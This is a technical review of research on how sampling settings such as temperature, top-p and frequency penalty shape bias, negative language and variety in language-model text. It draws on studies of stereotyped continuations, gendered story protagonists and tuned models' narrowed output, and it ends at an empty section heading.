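*An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness* (Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) measured negative language in two base models that are now obsolete, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. The researchers gave the models the start of a sentence to finish. Some prompts, such as "The man worked as" or "The gay person was known for", named a group by gender, race, religion or sexual orientation. Others were the openings of Wikipedia sentences about men and women, and the researchers removed people's names before scoring the results. The models wrote 100 continuations of each prompt at each of six temperatures from 0.4 to 0.9. The researchers also tested a range of top-p and top-k values.

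They scored each continuation for sentiment and regard. Sentiment is how positive or negative the wording is, measured by a program that uses a list of rated words and some rules about context. Regard is how highly the sentence makes a reader think of the person in it, measured by a classifier, a model that learned from sentences people had labelled. "The nurse was known for fighting a terrible disease" contains negative words but shows the nurse in a good light.

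The test shows how much of the text is negative and how unevenly that negative text is spread across groups. It can't measure group skew, because the prompts fix who appears in the text.

Settings that produced more varied text also produced more negative text. The correlation was above 0.83 for the prompts that name groups and above 0.90 for the Wikipedia prompts, for every sampling method and score tested.

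The gaps between groups shrank at the same time. Raising the temperature increased the share of GPT-2's continuations with negative regard from 15.6% to 28.1% for women and from 26.6% to 32.9% for men. The gap fell from 11 percentage points to about 5 only because the share increased more for women. The higher temperature made the text more negative about both groups, even though it would seem fairer to a researcher who looked only at the gap.

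A likely reason is that a higher temperature weakens all the model's preferences, including those that depend on whether the prompt says "man" or "woman". The continuations for the two groups therefore become more alike. They also become more negative, presumably because many of the less likely continuations are negative.

Dhamala and colleagues also checked whether the words themselves had changed, by counting how many came from a list of 4,783 negative words. For this test they varied top-p and kept temperature fixed. As p rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of negative words rose from 0.34% to 1.67% in continuations about Christians and from 2.26% to 2.63% in those about atheists. The increase was again larger for the group that started with the lower share.

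In a few published examples, the likely continuation is a stereotype. At p = 0.2, which is close to greedy decoding, the woman in one continuation was a prostitute and the man was a mechanic. At p = 0.8, she was a social worker and he was a lab technician. The researchers chose these examples, so the examples show that the pattern can occur but not how often.

A scoring program that learned from good sentences might score clumsy text as hostile, which would make high temperatures look worse than they are. To check this, Dhamala and colleagues had people label 164 poor continuations, and the labels correlated with the automatic scores at 0.72 for regard and 0.51 for sentiment. They also scrambled 1,489 good sentences by swapping words at random. The share with negative regard fell from 23.9% to 23.7% with a 10% swap and to 21.7% with a 50% swap, so scrambled word order can't explain the rise.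 But scrambled sentences keep all their words, while a high temperature brings in strange new ones, and the program might score those differently.

In their temperature results, three of the four correlations between quality and negativity were between −0.84 and −0.88, so the temperatures that gave more negative text usually also gave text that people rated lower. This suggests that negative language was related to how good people thought the writing was, although they concluded that it was not. A writer who raises the temperature of such a model may get prose that is both worse and more negative.

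### Greedy decoding and unstable ratios

Other evidence from the same year is less consistent. In *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022) had GPT-2 continue the same kind of Wikipedia openings and scored the continuations for toxicity. They divided the average score for text about women by the average for text about men, so a ratio above 1 means the text about women was more toxic.

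Greedy decoding gave much higher ratios than sampling. This fits the idea that a low temperature exaggerates a model's preferences, but the evidence is weak. Greedy decoding yields only one continuation per prompt, compared with 20 for the other settings, so a few toxic sentences could have changed the ratio greatly. The sampled text did not follow a simple pattern either, since continuations of ten tokens were more toxic about men at T = 0.6 and about women at T = 1.

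Tests on GPT-3 show how much such a result depends on the method. Akyürek and colleagues used two sets of prompts and two programs for scoring toxicity, Detoxify and Perspective. Four of the comparisons were:

| Prompts and length | Program | Ratio at T = 0.6 | Ratio at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia openings, 10 tokens | Detoxify | 1.60 | 1.83 |
| Wikipedia openings, 10 tokens | Perspective | 0.84 | 0.85 |
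| Simple templates, 30 tokens | Detoxify | 1.88 | 1.31 |
| Simple templates, 30 tokens | Perspective | 1.36 | 1.29 |

On the Wikipedia openings, changing the temperature made far less difference than changing the scoring program, which reversed the finding about which gender the text treated worse. When measured with Detoxify, the gap between genders shrank at the higher temperature on the templates but grew on the Wikipedia openings. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because there were only five continuations per prompt.

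The programs also flag sentences that are not hostile to the person in the prompt. One continuation of a prompt about a bride described a man attacking her and scored 0.98 out of 1 for toxicity. The sentence is disturbing, but it doesn't demean the bride.

### From training data to output

In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) studied group skew directly, using OLMo-7B, a model whose training text is public. They searched that text for 220 occupations and counted the gendered words in the same sentences. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones.

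They then prompted the base model and two tuned versions to write about each occupation. The prompts were neutral, flattering or critical, and none mentioned gender. Each model wrote 50 responses per prompt at four settings: T = 1, T = 0.7, top-k with k = 40, and top-p with p = 0.9. The models wrote more than three million responses, and the researchers kept those that contained gendered words of only one kind.

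The base model slightly exaggerated the gender imbalance in its training text. It averaged 0.35, or an 85 to 15 split, on a scale from 0 (an even split between men and women) to 0.5 (only one gender). The version with only supervised fine-tuning averaged 0.21. The version that also had preference training averaged 0.25, but it over-represented women instead of men in most occupations.

The sampling settings mattered much less, according to Thaler and colleagues. The settings and the type of prompt together explained under 3% of the variation in the share of women. The effects were statistically significant, but with so many texts, even a tiny effect would be significant.

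The study shows that temperature matters less than occupation, but temperature could still have a moderate effect, because occupations differ so much from one another that such an effect might explain only 3% of the variation. By the odds rule, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 would turn a split of 85 to 15 into one of 92 to 8. If that happened at one of the four settings, and the share of women in different occupations typically varied by 20 points around the average, the 7-point shift would explain only about 2% of the variation.

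### A strong preference at a high temperature

The clearest example from a tuned model is GPT-4o's bias towards the digit 7. In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked it for a random digit from 0 to 9. An even choice would give each digit 10% of the time. GPT-4o answered 7 every time at T = 0, about 70% of the time at T = 0.7 and about 40% at T = 1.5. When they asked it to choose at random between Trump and Biden, it still favoured Biden at T = 1.5.

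The digit is a good test of the odds rule because it is a single token. If the other nine digits were equally likely, a 70% share for 7 at T = 0.7 would fall to 32% at T = 1.5. If some of them were more likely than others, the share of 7 would stay higher, so the measured 40% is plausible. Temperature therefore worked about as the formula predicts, and the preference for 7 was still strong at a setting where many models produce nonsense.

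Keeping the model's earlier answers in the conversation worked much better. When Vo and colleagues asked for 30 digits in one conversation, GPT-4o gave each digit about equally often. On similar questions with four options, the most common answer made up 77% of answers across separate conversations but 29% within one conversation. The model could produce a balanced set, but in separate conversations it had no access to its earlier answers.

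### How averages hide skew

Temperature seems to have had almost no effect on the share of female protagonists when Che and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B, a tuned model, write short stories about people in 60 occupations. The protagonist was a woman in 78.6% of stories at T = 1, 79.3% at T = 0.7 and 81.7% under greedy decoding. If every prompt had a 78.6% chance of producing a woman at T = 1, the odds rule would predict 86.5% at T = 0.7 and 100% under greedy decoding.

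The likely explanation is that the prompts differ, and lowering the temperature moves them in opposite directions, so the changes nearly cancel out in the average. For example, given ten occupations at T = 1, a model might write about a woman 95% of the time for eight of them and 13% of the time for the other two, an average of 78.6%. At T = 0.7, the eight rise to 98.5% and the two fall to 6%, which brings the average to 80%. Under greedy decoding, the eight are always women and the two always men, and the average is still 80%.

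Within each occupation, however, greedy decoding produces only one gender, so someone who asks for ten stories about a carpenter gets ten male carpenters or ten female ones. An average across occupations can't reveal this, because it doesn't measure the variety within each one.

The same problem affects *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026), a study of medical cases by Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues. They wrote 50 case descriptions in which the patient's sex made no difference to the initial diagnosis, removed every mention of sex, and asked four tuned models to label each patient male or female. The models labelled every case ten times at temperatures of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0.

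At T = 0.5, GPT-4o mini chose "female" in 70% of answers, DeepSeek in 61%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 59% and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 36%. Temperature had no detectable effect on the overall share of "female" answers (p = 0.95). All four models labelled every psychiatry, rheumatology and haematology patient female, and every cardiology and urology patient male. If a model's preference in such a case is very strong, changing the temperature will rarely change the answer. Odds of 99 to 1 at T = 1 become 96 to 4 at T = 1.5, and the study tested no temperature above 1. In cases with weaker preferences, the share of "female" answers could have risen in some and fallen in others, leaving the overall share unchanged.

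Tsintsiper and colleagues report that temperature affected different models differently, but their statistics don't support this. The test they cite appears to compare all 12 combinations of model and temperature at once, and it gives a chi-squared value (a measure of how far the results depart from chance) of 364.8. The differences between models alone give 363.6, so temperature adds almost nothing, either on its own or in combination with the model.

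Allowing the models to decline made a much larger difference. GPT-4o mini then declined in every case, Claude in 84%, Gemini in 80% and DeepSeek in 58% at T = 0.5. Temperature had no detectable effect on these answers either.

In another experiment, the models listed five possible diagnoses for a male and a female version of each case. For GPT-4o mini, the overlap between the two lists, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.76 at T = 0.2 to 0.50 at T = 1.0. Tsintsiper and colleagues took this to mean that random sampling amplifies the differences between the sexes. But the experiment compared only male lists with female ones, and a higher temperature also makes two lists for the same patient differ more, so much of the drop may be ordinary across-text variety.

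### Noisy and narrow tests

Sampling noise makes other results hard to interpret. In *SPAGBias*, Su, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked six tuned models whether men or women were more likely to be found in each of 62 places, including kitchens, garages and sports fields. The share of answers naming men differed by only 5 to 7 percentage points on average across temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.

Models varied widely around this average. Phi-3, which had a significant preference for every place, barely changed. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter chat model, which had a significant preference for only 32 places, changed by 19 to 25 points. The odds rule predicts this pattern, because temperature can change a moderate preference more than a strong one. But Su and colleagues collected only ten answers per place at each setting. Two sets of ten answers from a model with no preference would differ by about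 18 points on average, so chance may account for much of the change in DeepSeek.

The order of the options also affected the answers. Some models often reversed their choice for places such as bedrooms and bus stops when "women" came first. Su and colleagues warn that their figures for prompt wording and temperature aren't comparable, so the study can't show which matters more.

In *DIF*, Yin and Huang (2025) measured whether a model gets worse at maths when the prompt gives it a social identity, such as "a helpful Asian American assistant". They counted correct answers and ignored the wording, so the test measures neither group skew nor loaded language. They ran 1,000 school maths questions with 21 identities on eight open models, and scored each model on a scale where 100 means identity made no difference.

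The scores showed no clear pattern between T = 0.2 and T = 1.0. Llama-3.2-3B's score fell from 76.9 to 58.2, while Mistral-7B's rose from 70.1 to 75.8. The scoring method adds to the noise because it counts any difference in accuracy, up or down, from the version without an identity. Random variation therefore lowers the score even if identity has no effect.

These tests also use isolated questions, and a model may choose differently in the middle of a draft. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) gave five open models sentences with a missing pronoun, such as one about a mechanic who calls a customer. Without context, four of the models chose pronouns that matched common stereotypes to some degree.

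The researchers then added a sentence containing a pronoun for the other person, the customer. The customer's pronoun doesn't indicate the mechanic's gender, but in most models it predicted the missing pronoun better than anything else they examined, including the stereotype. The link with stereotypes weakened or disappeared in most cases. An effect of temperature on stereotypes in single sentences may therefore not carry over to a page that already mentions several people.

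### Models that don't write in order

Temperature can also have little effect because of how the software picks words. Che and colleagues mainly studied diffusion language models, which fill in a row of blanks over several steps. At each step, the default software for one such model, LLaDA, draws a word for every blank but keeps only the draws with the highest probability. If "he" is more likely than "she", the software is more likely to discard a drawn "she" than a drawn "he" and leave the blank unfilled.

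Che and colleagues compared the model's own odds of a female protagonist with the odds in the finished stories, and summarised the relationship as a slope. A slope of 1 means the stories follow the model's own odds, and a higher slope means they exaggerate the model's bias. In an ordinary model, the odds rule makes the slope 1/T for a single choice, so it would fall from 3.3 at T = 0.3 to 0.8 at T = 1.3. With LLaDA's default software, it fell only from 2.0 to 1.4.

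When they changed the software so that it no longer favoured likely draws, the slope did fall roughly as the odds rule predicts. Somewhere between T = 0.7 and T = 1 it reached 1, where the choice of protagonists matches the model's own odds, but by then the stories were barely readable. At T = 1, their fluency score was 1.7 out of 5.

### Frequency penalty and repeated pronouns

These experiments varied temperature and truncation, but not frequency penalty. Its effects on bias are therefore predictions from the formula, not measurements.

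In a long story about a nurse who is a woman, the odds of "she" over "he" might be 1,000 to 1 where the next word has to be a pronoun for her. With a frequency penalty of 0.5 at T = 1, twelve earlier uses of "she" cut those odds to about 2.5 to 1. After fourteen uses, "he" is slightly more likely. The penalty would then start to change the nurse's gender halfway through the story, which is an error rather than an improvement in gender balance.

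In practice, the model would probably replace "she" with other words first. It could use the nurse's name, although the penalty affects names too, or write "the nurse", "the young woman" or "the tired brunette". Some of these phrases draw more attention to her sex or looks than "she" does, so a penalty might add loaded language while making the text less repetitive. The model could also bring in a male character, because "he" and "his" have no penalty yet.

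The frequency penalty can affect stories about women more than stories about men because "her" corresponds to both "his" and "him", so its count rises faster. Suppose a story needs eight possessive pronouns and four object pronouns. If it is about a woman, it uses "her" twelve times, and a penalty of 0.5 lowers the word's score by 6. If it is about a man, it uses "his" eight times and "him" four times, and the same penalty lowers their scores by 4 and 2. The next time the story needs a possessive, the penalty cuts the odds of "her" about seven times as much as those of "his". A high setting might therefore damage stories about women sooner than stories about men.

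The penalty would have little effect on which gender the model chooses first, because its counts restart with each reply. If a single reply contained ten stories, the counts would carry over from one story to the next, and the later nurses might be men. The digits chosen by the model in Vo and colleagues' study also became balanced when its input included its earlier answers, but there the model adjusted its choices to the text. A penalty for repeating "she" would favour "he" even in the middle of a story about a woman.

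At moderate settings, the penalty might also offset the effect of earlier pronouns that Kumar and colleagues found. If the model itself has just written "she" about a customer, it becomes more likely to write "she" about the mechanic too. A penalty of 0.5 cuts the odds of "she" by 39% after one earlier use. Whether that is enough depends on the strength of the effect, which varied widely between models.

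Group names raise a similar problem. An essay about Muslims in Britain has to repeat "Muslim", and a high penalty would push the model towards "the community", "believers" or "these people". These terms are vaguer, and "these people" can sound hostile. In an essay that compares two groups, the penalty would fall more heavily on the name that appears more often, which might shift attention to the other group.

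A frequency penalty would do little to reduce loaded words. It doesn't affect a word's first use, and one insult is enough to spoil a text. After the model has written "bossy", a penalty of 0.5 makes a second "bossy" somewhat less likely, but it also makes "domineering" and "shrill" more likely. A program that counts negative words might find just as many as it would without the penalty.

### A score for gendered associations

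A direct test of these predictions would need a way to measure which words appear near which gender. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Societal Biases in Language Generation*, describe a suitable score in their survey of the field. For each word $w$, it compares how often the word occurs near female terms such as "she" and "woman" with how often it occurs near male ones:

$$b(w) = \left|\ln \frac{P(w \mid \text{female terms})}{P(w \mid \text{male terms})}\right|$$

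A word that is equally common near male and female terms has a $b(w)$ of 0. If "gentle" is three times as common near female terms as near male terms, it scores ln 3, or about 1.1. The score for a collection of texts is the average of $b(w)$ over all its words. GenBit, a Microsoft tool for measuring gender bias in text, uses the same kind of comparison.

The score compares rates, so it doesn't measure group skew. A set of stories with nine women for every man could score 0 if the same words surround both. It doesn't measure loaded language either, because "gentle" and "hysterical" count the same if their rates differ equally between women and men.

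A frequency penalty could raise this score without making the text more stereotyped. It discourages repeats, so more words occur only once, and each of these is near words for one gender and not the other. The formula then divides by zero or takes the logarithm of zero. A common fix is to add 1 to every count, which gives such a word a score of about ln 2, or 0.69, if the two genders are equally common. "Teapot" would then look like a gendered word if it appeared once, near a word for a woman. A high temperature could also make a text look more biased than it is, because misspelled words would inflate this score in the same way, as they do the measures of vocabulary.

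## Why temperature does less in tuned models

In several of the experiments so far, temperature changed the output of base models a great deal and that of tuned models only a little. This is probably because tuning leaves many choices so lopsided that no ordinary temperature can even them out. Temperature still varies the wording of a tuned model's stories but has much less effect on what happens in them.

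### Lopsided choices

Suppose a base model opens a story about a lighthouse with a storm 60% of the time and with a letter 40% of the time. Tuning then raises the storm to 99%. If the opening were a single choice, the odds rule would give these splits between storm and letter:

| Temperature | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 88:12 | Practically 100:0 |
| 0.5 | 69:31 | 99.99:0.01 |
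| 1 | 60:40 | 99:1 |
| 1.5 | 57:43 | 96:4 |
| 2 | 55:45 | 91:9 |

Between T = 0.2 and T = 1, the storm's share falls by 28 points before tuning and by only 1 point after it. Above T = 1, both splits move by a few points, but the tuned model's storm share starts much higher. Ten stories from the base model at T = 1 would almost certainly include both openings. Ten stories from the tuned model at T = 1.5 would still have a 63% chance of all opening with a storm. Returning the tuned model to a 60:40 split would take a temperature of about 11, and text usually becomes incoherent at much lower temperatures.

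### Where the concentration comes from

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the problem to the people whose ratings guide preference training. Psychologists have long known that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. To test whether this affects ratings, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public dataset in which raters had judged both answers equally correct. The answer to which a base model assigned the higher probability tended to get the higher score for helpfulness.

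They model the reward for an answer $y$ as its true quality plus a bonus for being probable:

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is the base model's probability of writing the whole answer, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text. Preference training maximises the reward minus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from the base model. The best solution is:

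$$\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels. The odds between them are then the base model's odds raised to the power $1+\alpha/\beta$, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. If $\alpha$ is four times $\beta$, the power is 5, which corresponds to T = 0.2 and turns odds of 60:40 into 88:12.

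The formula also shows why raising the temperature doesn't simply reverse the effect. Sampling at T = 5 would cancel the power of 5, but it would also weaken the last factor, which makes good answers more likely than bad ones. In practice, the software can only apply the temperature to each token, not to whole answers, which makes nonsense even more likely.

Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and the more probable one may be clearer, so the ratings don't prove that raters are biased towards the familiar. The concentration would occur either way, as long as more probable answers receive higher rewards.

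But preference training can't be the only cause. Zhang and colleagues also had Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, continue poems at each stage of its training, and measured how much the continuations of the same poem differed in meaning. The score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training. Each stage removed about half of the remaining variety, and the larger drop in percentage points came before preference training began.

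The chat format may also contribute. Tuned models receive each request inside a fixed template with special markers that show whose turn it is. Yun, An and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Format* that these markers narrow what a model writes, and that its answers stay similar in meaning even at high temperatures.

Reasoning models get a further round of training that rewards correct final answers. *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues, 2026) examined one such model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, on maths, science and coding problems. The model's most likely next token typically had a probability above 90%, and the top two together had more than 99%. Some of this concentration is normal, because many tokens are easy for any model to predict.

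The comparison with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a sister model that lacked the extra training, is stronger evidence. Each model had up to 16 attempts at a problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, so a model could gain by trying different approaches. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.6 helped the Instruct version but made the Thinking version slightly worse. The Thinking version already solved 97% to 99% of the problems in two of the maths sets, which could explain why it didn't improve there, but not why it got worse.

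Temperature acts only on the model's final scores, which the model computes in many successive layers. Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues turned the results of earlier layers into probabilities and found them much less concentrated than the final ones, so the alternatives were still present in the model's computation. Mixing some of these earlier probabilities into the final ones raised the share of problems solved within 16 attempts by only about one percentage point.

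### One temperature for every token

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that answers it gives a 70% probability are correct 70% of the time. Base models are usually fairly well calibrated, but preference training tends to make them overconfident. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to correct this overconfidence by adjusting the temperature in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*.

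They compared a single temperature for all tokens with a small added network that picks a temperature for each token. These are the calibration errors of Llama-2-7b-Chat on three sets of questions, where 0 is perfect:

| Questions | No correction | One temperature | A temperature per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |

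The single temperature hardly helped, because tuning distorts some kinds of token far more than others, and the answer takes up only a small part of the text's tokens. It helped more with the 13-billion-parameter version on TriviaQA, where it cut the error from 0.150 to 0.065, almost as low as the 0.061 that the added network achieved.

Xie and colleagues measured confidence rather than variety, but stories probably have the same problem. Grammar determines most tokens in a story, and a few tokens decide the plot. A temperature high enough to vary the plot would also make grammatical errors more likely.

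In three stories that Zhang and colleagues print, random sampling changed the household objects but not the plot or even the names. The model had to begin each story with "Without a goodbye". In all three, a woman named Elara vanishes, her side of the bed is cold, and a man named Liam is left behind. One story mentions a mug on the drying rack, another a note on the fridge, and the third a half-read book.

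### Tests on stories

People often called temperature the "creativity parameter" of language models. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) tested this idea early on in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* They gave Llama 2-Chat, a tuned model with 70 billion parameters, the prompt "Write a story." and generated 100 stories at each of seven temperatures from 0.001 to 2. Stories written at high temperatures covered much the same range of meanings as those written at low ones. A higher temperature mainly made a small sample more likely to include an unusual story.

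They also asked 36 people to rate 31 of the stories on five-point scales. Each increase of 1 in temperature raised novelty by about 0.3 points and made the stories about 0.24 points harder to follow. Going from almost 0 to 2 would add only about 0.6 points of novelty. But the study used a single prompt and at most five stories per temperature. It also sampled only from the 50 most likely tokens, which kept the stories readable at T = 2 but limited the effect of a high temperature.

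Thennal and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared plots directly. They collected 44 prompts from a Reddit story-writing forum, along with stories people had posted in reply, and had ten models write stories for the same prompts. A judge then read a reference story and chose which of two others had the more similar plot. A model's self-similarity is how often the judge matched one of that model's stories with another by the same model rather than with one by another writer.

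Self-similarity was between 80% and 90% for most of the larger models but 30.8% for people, which means the judge usually found a person's story closer to a model's than to another person's. Thennal and Hatzel conclude that the leading models write a kind of average story, close to many human stories but without the differences between them.

The temperature test used OLMo 3 7B after supervised fine-tuning, then after preference training, and then after a final round of reinforcement learning, which trains on rewards for the model's own answers. It combined five temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0 with four top-p values from 0.85 to 1.0. Temperature had an appreciable effect only on the version with supervised fine-tuning alone. With p = 0.9, that version's self-similarity fell from 99.2% at T = 0.2 to 76.9% at T = 1.0. Top-p had no consistent effect on any version.

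This agrees with the idea that preference training makes the choices too lopsided for temperature to matter, but the measure may miss some change. The judge recorded only which story was closer, so the score would stay the same if two stories by the same model grew further apart but remained closer to each other than to anyone else's. The judge was also a small model that agreed with human readers 77% of the time, and the test stopped at T = 1.

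Thennal and Hatzel cite two papers, one by Xie and colleagues and one by Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues, to explain the weak effect of temperature. Neither paper tested stories, so they support the explanation only indirectly.

Telling the models to avoid earlier stories didn't help much either. The models took turns, and each received all the earlier stories for the prompt, including other models' stories, with an instruction to write something as different as possible. Self-similarity fell, but the models' stories remained far closer to one another than to people's. GPT-4o did balance its random digits when its input included its earlier answers, but digits are easier because there are only ten options and the earlier answers show which ones are underused.

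Temperature also does little to make a tuned model's style more human. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, a detection program was 82.2% accurate on texts Llama-3.1-8B wrote at T = 0.3 and 79.5% accurate at T = 1.0, compared with 50% for guessing. The ranking of its style features by usefulness stayed much the same, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.93 for each pair of temperatures, and only the less important features changed places. The test compares the model's texts with human writing, so it can't show whether they became more different from one another.

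### Training a model for variety

If tuning causes the problem, different tuning might fix it. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B further on fiction. To make it follow instructions, they added 60% of the difference between the ordinary tuned model's weights and the base model's. Adding more of this difference improved the stories' quality but reduced their variety, which is fairly direct evidence that tuning itself removes variety.

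They then trained the model with rewards. It wrote ten stories for a prompt, and another model checked whether each story followed the prompt, was complete and contained no chatty remarks such as "Here is your story". A story that failed two of these checks received no variety reward. Otherwise, its variety reward was the average of its scores for genre, style, tone and names.

The scores for genre, style and tone are highest when the ten stories are spread evenly over the categories. There are three tones (humorous, somber and neutral), so an even spread is four stories of one tone and three of each of the others. If seven stories are somber, each of the seven scores 0.5 for tone, and if all ten are somber, each scores 0. The name score drops steeply when stories share names. A story with one named character scores 1 if no other story uses the name, 0.55 if one other does and 0.05 if four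 others do.

The researchers also measured how far apart in meaning the ten stories were, which was not part of the reward:

| Temperature | Ordinary tuned model | Model trained for variety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.116 | 0.215 |
| 1.0 | 0.125 | 0.226 |
| 1.2 | 0.138 | 0.236 |

The retrained model was more varied at T = 0.8 than the ordinary one at T = 1.2. Retraining raised the variety score by 0.099 at T = 0.8, while raising the ordinary model's temperature from 0.8 to 1.2 added 0.022. Stories by people still scored higher than the retrained model's, at 0.297.

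Applying the rewards directly to the ordinary tuned model raised its average variety reward by only 18%, compared with 87% for the full method. If a model almost never writes comedies, the training has few comedies to reward. People who read sets of five stories rated the full method's variety at 3.9 out of 5, compared with 3.0 and 2.8 for two other training methods, but they didn't rate the ordinary model.

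*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result on a simpler task, in which a model's answers should follow a target distribution. Even with the best temperature chosen for each prompt in hindsight, ten of twelve models matched the target less closely than versions with extra training.

### Asking for several answers at once

Most writers can't retrain a model, but they can change the prompt. *Verbalized Sampling* describes prompting a model for, say, five jokes about coffee in one reply, each with its probability. A model asked for one joke keeps telling the most likely one, but its most likely reply to the request for five is a list, which normally contains different jokes.

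By an automatic measure, this method made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for them one at a time. For Tulu 3 after preference training, it raised the variety score for poems from 10.8% to about 30%, two-thirds of the base model's level. Stories beginning "Without a goodbye" included one about a friend's email about moving to Patagonia and another about the last star in the universe going out.

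The probabilities themselves may matter less than the list. Zhang and colleagues also had people rate pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One at a time | A list | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

A plain list gave nearly all the improvement for jokes, but most of the improvement for poems and stories came only with the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no clear benefit from the probabilities on simple questions with many right answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, a plain request for all of them scored 92.8% for coverage, while one of the versions with probabilities scored 87.2%. With Llama 8B, the version with probabilities was ahead by about one point. Zhang and colleagues also report that asking for a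 list lowered writing quality somewhat, especially in smaller models.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) describes asking a model 300 times to name one travel destination, and separately asking it to state the probabilities of many destinations in a single reply. The single choices clustered on very few places at both T = 0.2 and T = 1.0. The distance between the frequencies of these choices and the stated probabilities was 0.64 at T = 0.2 and 0.61 at T = 1.0, so raising the temperature barely brought the choices closer to the spread the model stated.

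*BehaviorBench* (2026) compared models' answers with those of real people on nine tasks. The distributions that models stated in words tended to be closer to the human ones than those built from repeated sampling.

### Where temperature still helps

Temperature still affects tuned models when their preferences are moderate. Raising it weakened GPT-4o's preference for the digit 7 and helped Qwen3-4B-Instruct and several older models find more solutions. It also made OLMo's stories less alike before preference training. Very low settings reduce variety. At T = 0.001, Llama 2-Chat produced only one story besides the greedy one.

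Adjusting the temperature can also add to the benefit of other methods. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4 and found that asking for a list of poems with probabilities balanced variety and quality better than asking for one poem at a time. Adjusting the temperature as well improved the balance further. In the retrained Llama model, raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1.2 increased the variety score by 0.021, almost exactly as much as in the ordinary model.

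## What reaches the text of people who write with a model

When someone writes with a model's help, temperature and frequency penalty affect only the text the model offers. The writer chooses what to use, edits some of it and writes the rest. In the studies so far, the finished text depends more clearly on which model made the suggestions, what they were about and what the writer did with them than on either setting. But the two settings varied together in the main dataset, so their separate effects are hard to detect there.

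### Which settings CoAuthor tested

CoAuthor, a public dataset from 2022, records 63 people writing with GPT-3 in 1,445 sessions. They wrote stories from prompts on a Reddit forum in 830 sessions and argumentative essays on topics from the New York Times in the other 615. At any point, a writer could ask for up to five suggested continuations, then accept one, with or without changing it, or dismiss them all. The software logged every keystroke, so researchers can tell which characters came from the person and which from GPT-3.

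Cheng, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence-centered Assessment for Writing with Generative AI*, give the temperatures, which differed by genre:

| Genre | Lower temperature | Higher temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Essays | 0.2 | 0.9 |

CoAuthor used a frequency penalty of 0, 0.5 or 1. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) later reused CoAuthor's "high randomness" setting, a temperature of 0.9 with a frequency penalty of 0.5.

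CoAuthor used four versions of GPT-3 and four temperatures, so each temperature apparently came with only one frequency penalty. If so, the penalty never changed while the temperature stayed the same, and no analysis of these sessions can isolate the penalty's effect. The effect of temperature might be measurable in one genre, if both of that genre's temperatures had the same penalty. This can't be true of both genres, because CoAuthor used three penalties and there would then have been only two. Comparing stories with essays can't isolate either effect, because they differ in vocabulary, sentence structure and characters whatever the settings.

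### Temperature and the way people wrote

Cheng and colleagues used CoAuthor to test whether temperature changes how people work with suggestions. They expected a low temperature to produce repetitive suggestions that writers would have to rework, and a high temperature to offer more choice, so that writers could more often find one to use unchanged.

They labelled each logged action, such as requesting a suggestion, accepting one or revising one's own sentence, and recorded which actions occurred together on the same sentence. They used these patterns to place each session on two scales. A high score on the first means the writer mostly composed and revised their own text instead of seeking suggestions. A high score on the second means the writer composed more and worked less with suggestions and edits.

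| Comparison | Difference on first scale | Difference on second scale |
|---|---|---|
| Higher against lower temperature | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Writer's share of the text above against below the median | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Stories against essays | 0.01 | −0.06 |

Neither difference for temperature was statistically significant, but the result doesn't rule out a moderate effect. The standard error of the first difference was 0.02, so the true value could plausibly be as high as 0.06, which is two-thirds of the difference linked to the writer's share. The two scales also capture only about a third of the variation between sessions, and temperature might have affected the rest.

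If people accept suggestions as readily at T = 0.9 as at T = 0.2, any difference in the wording of the suggestions passes into their texts, so the texts can differ even if people behave similarly at both temperatures.

### How choosing and mixing weaken the settings

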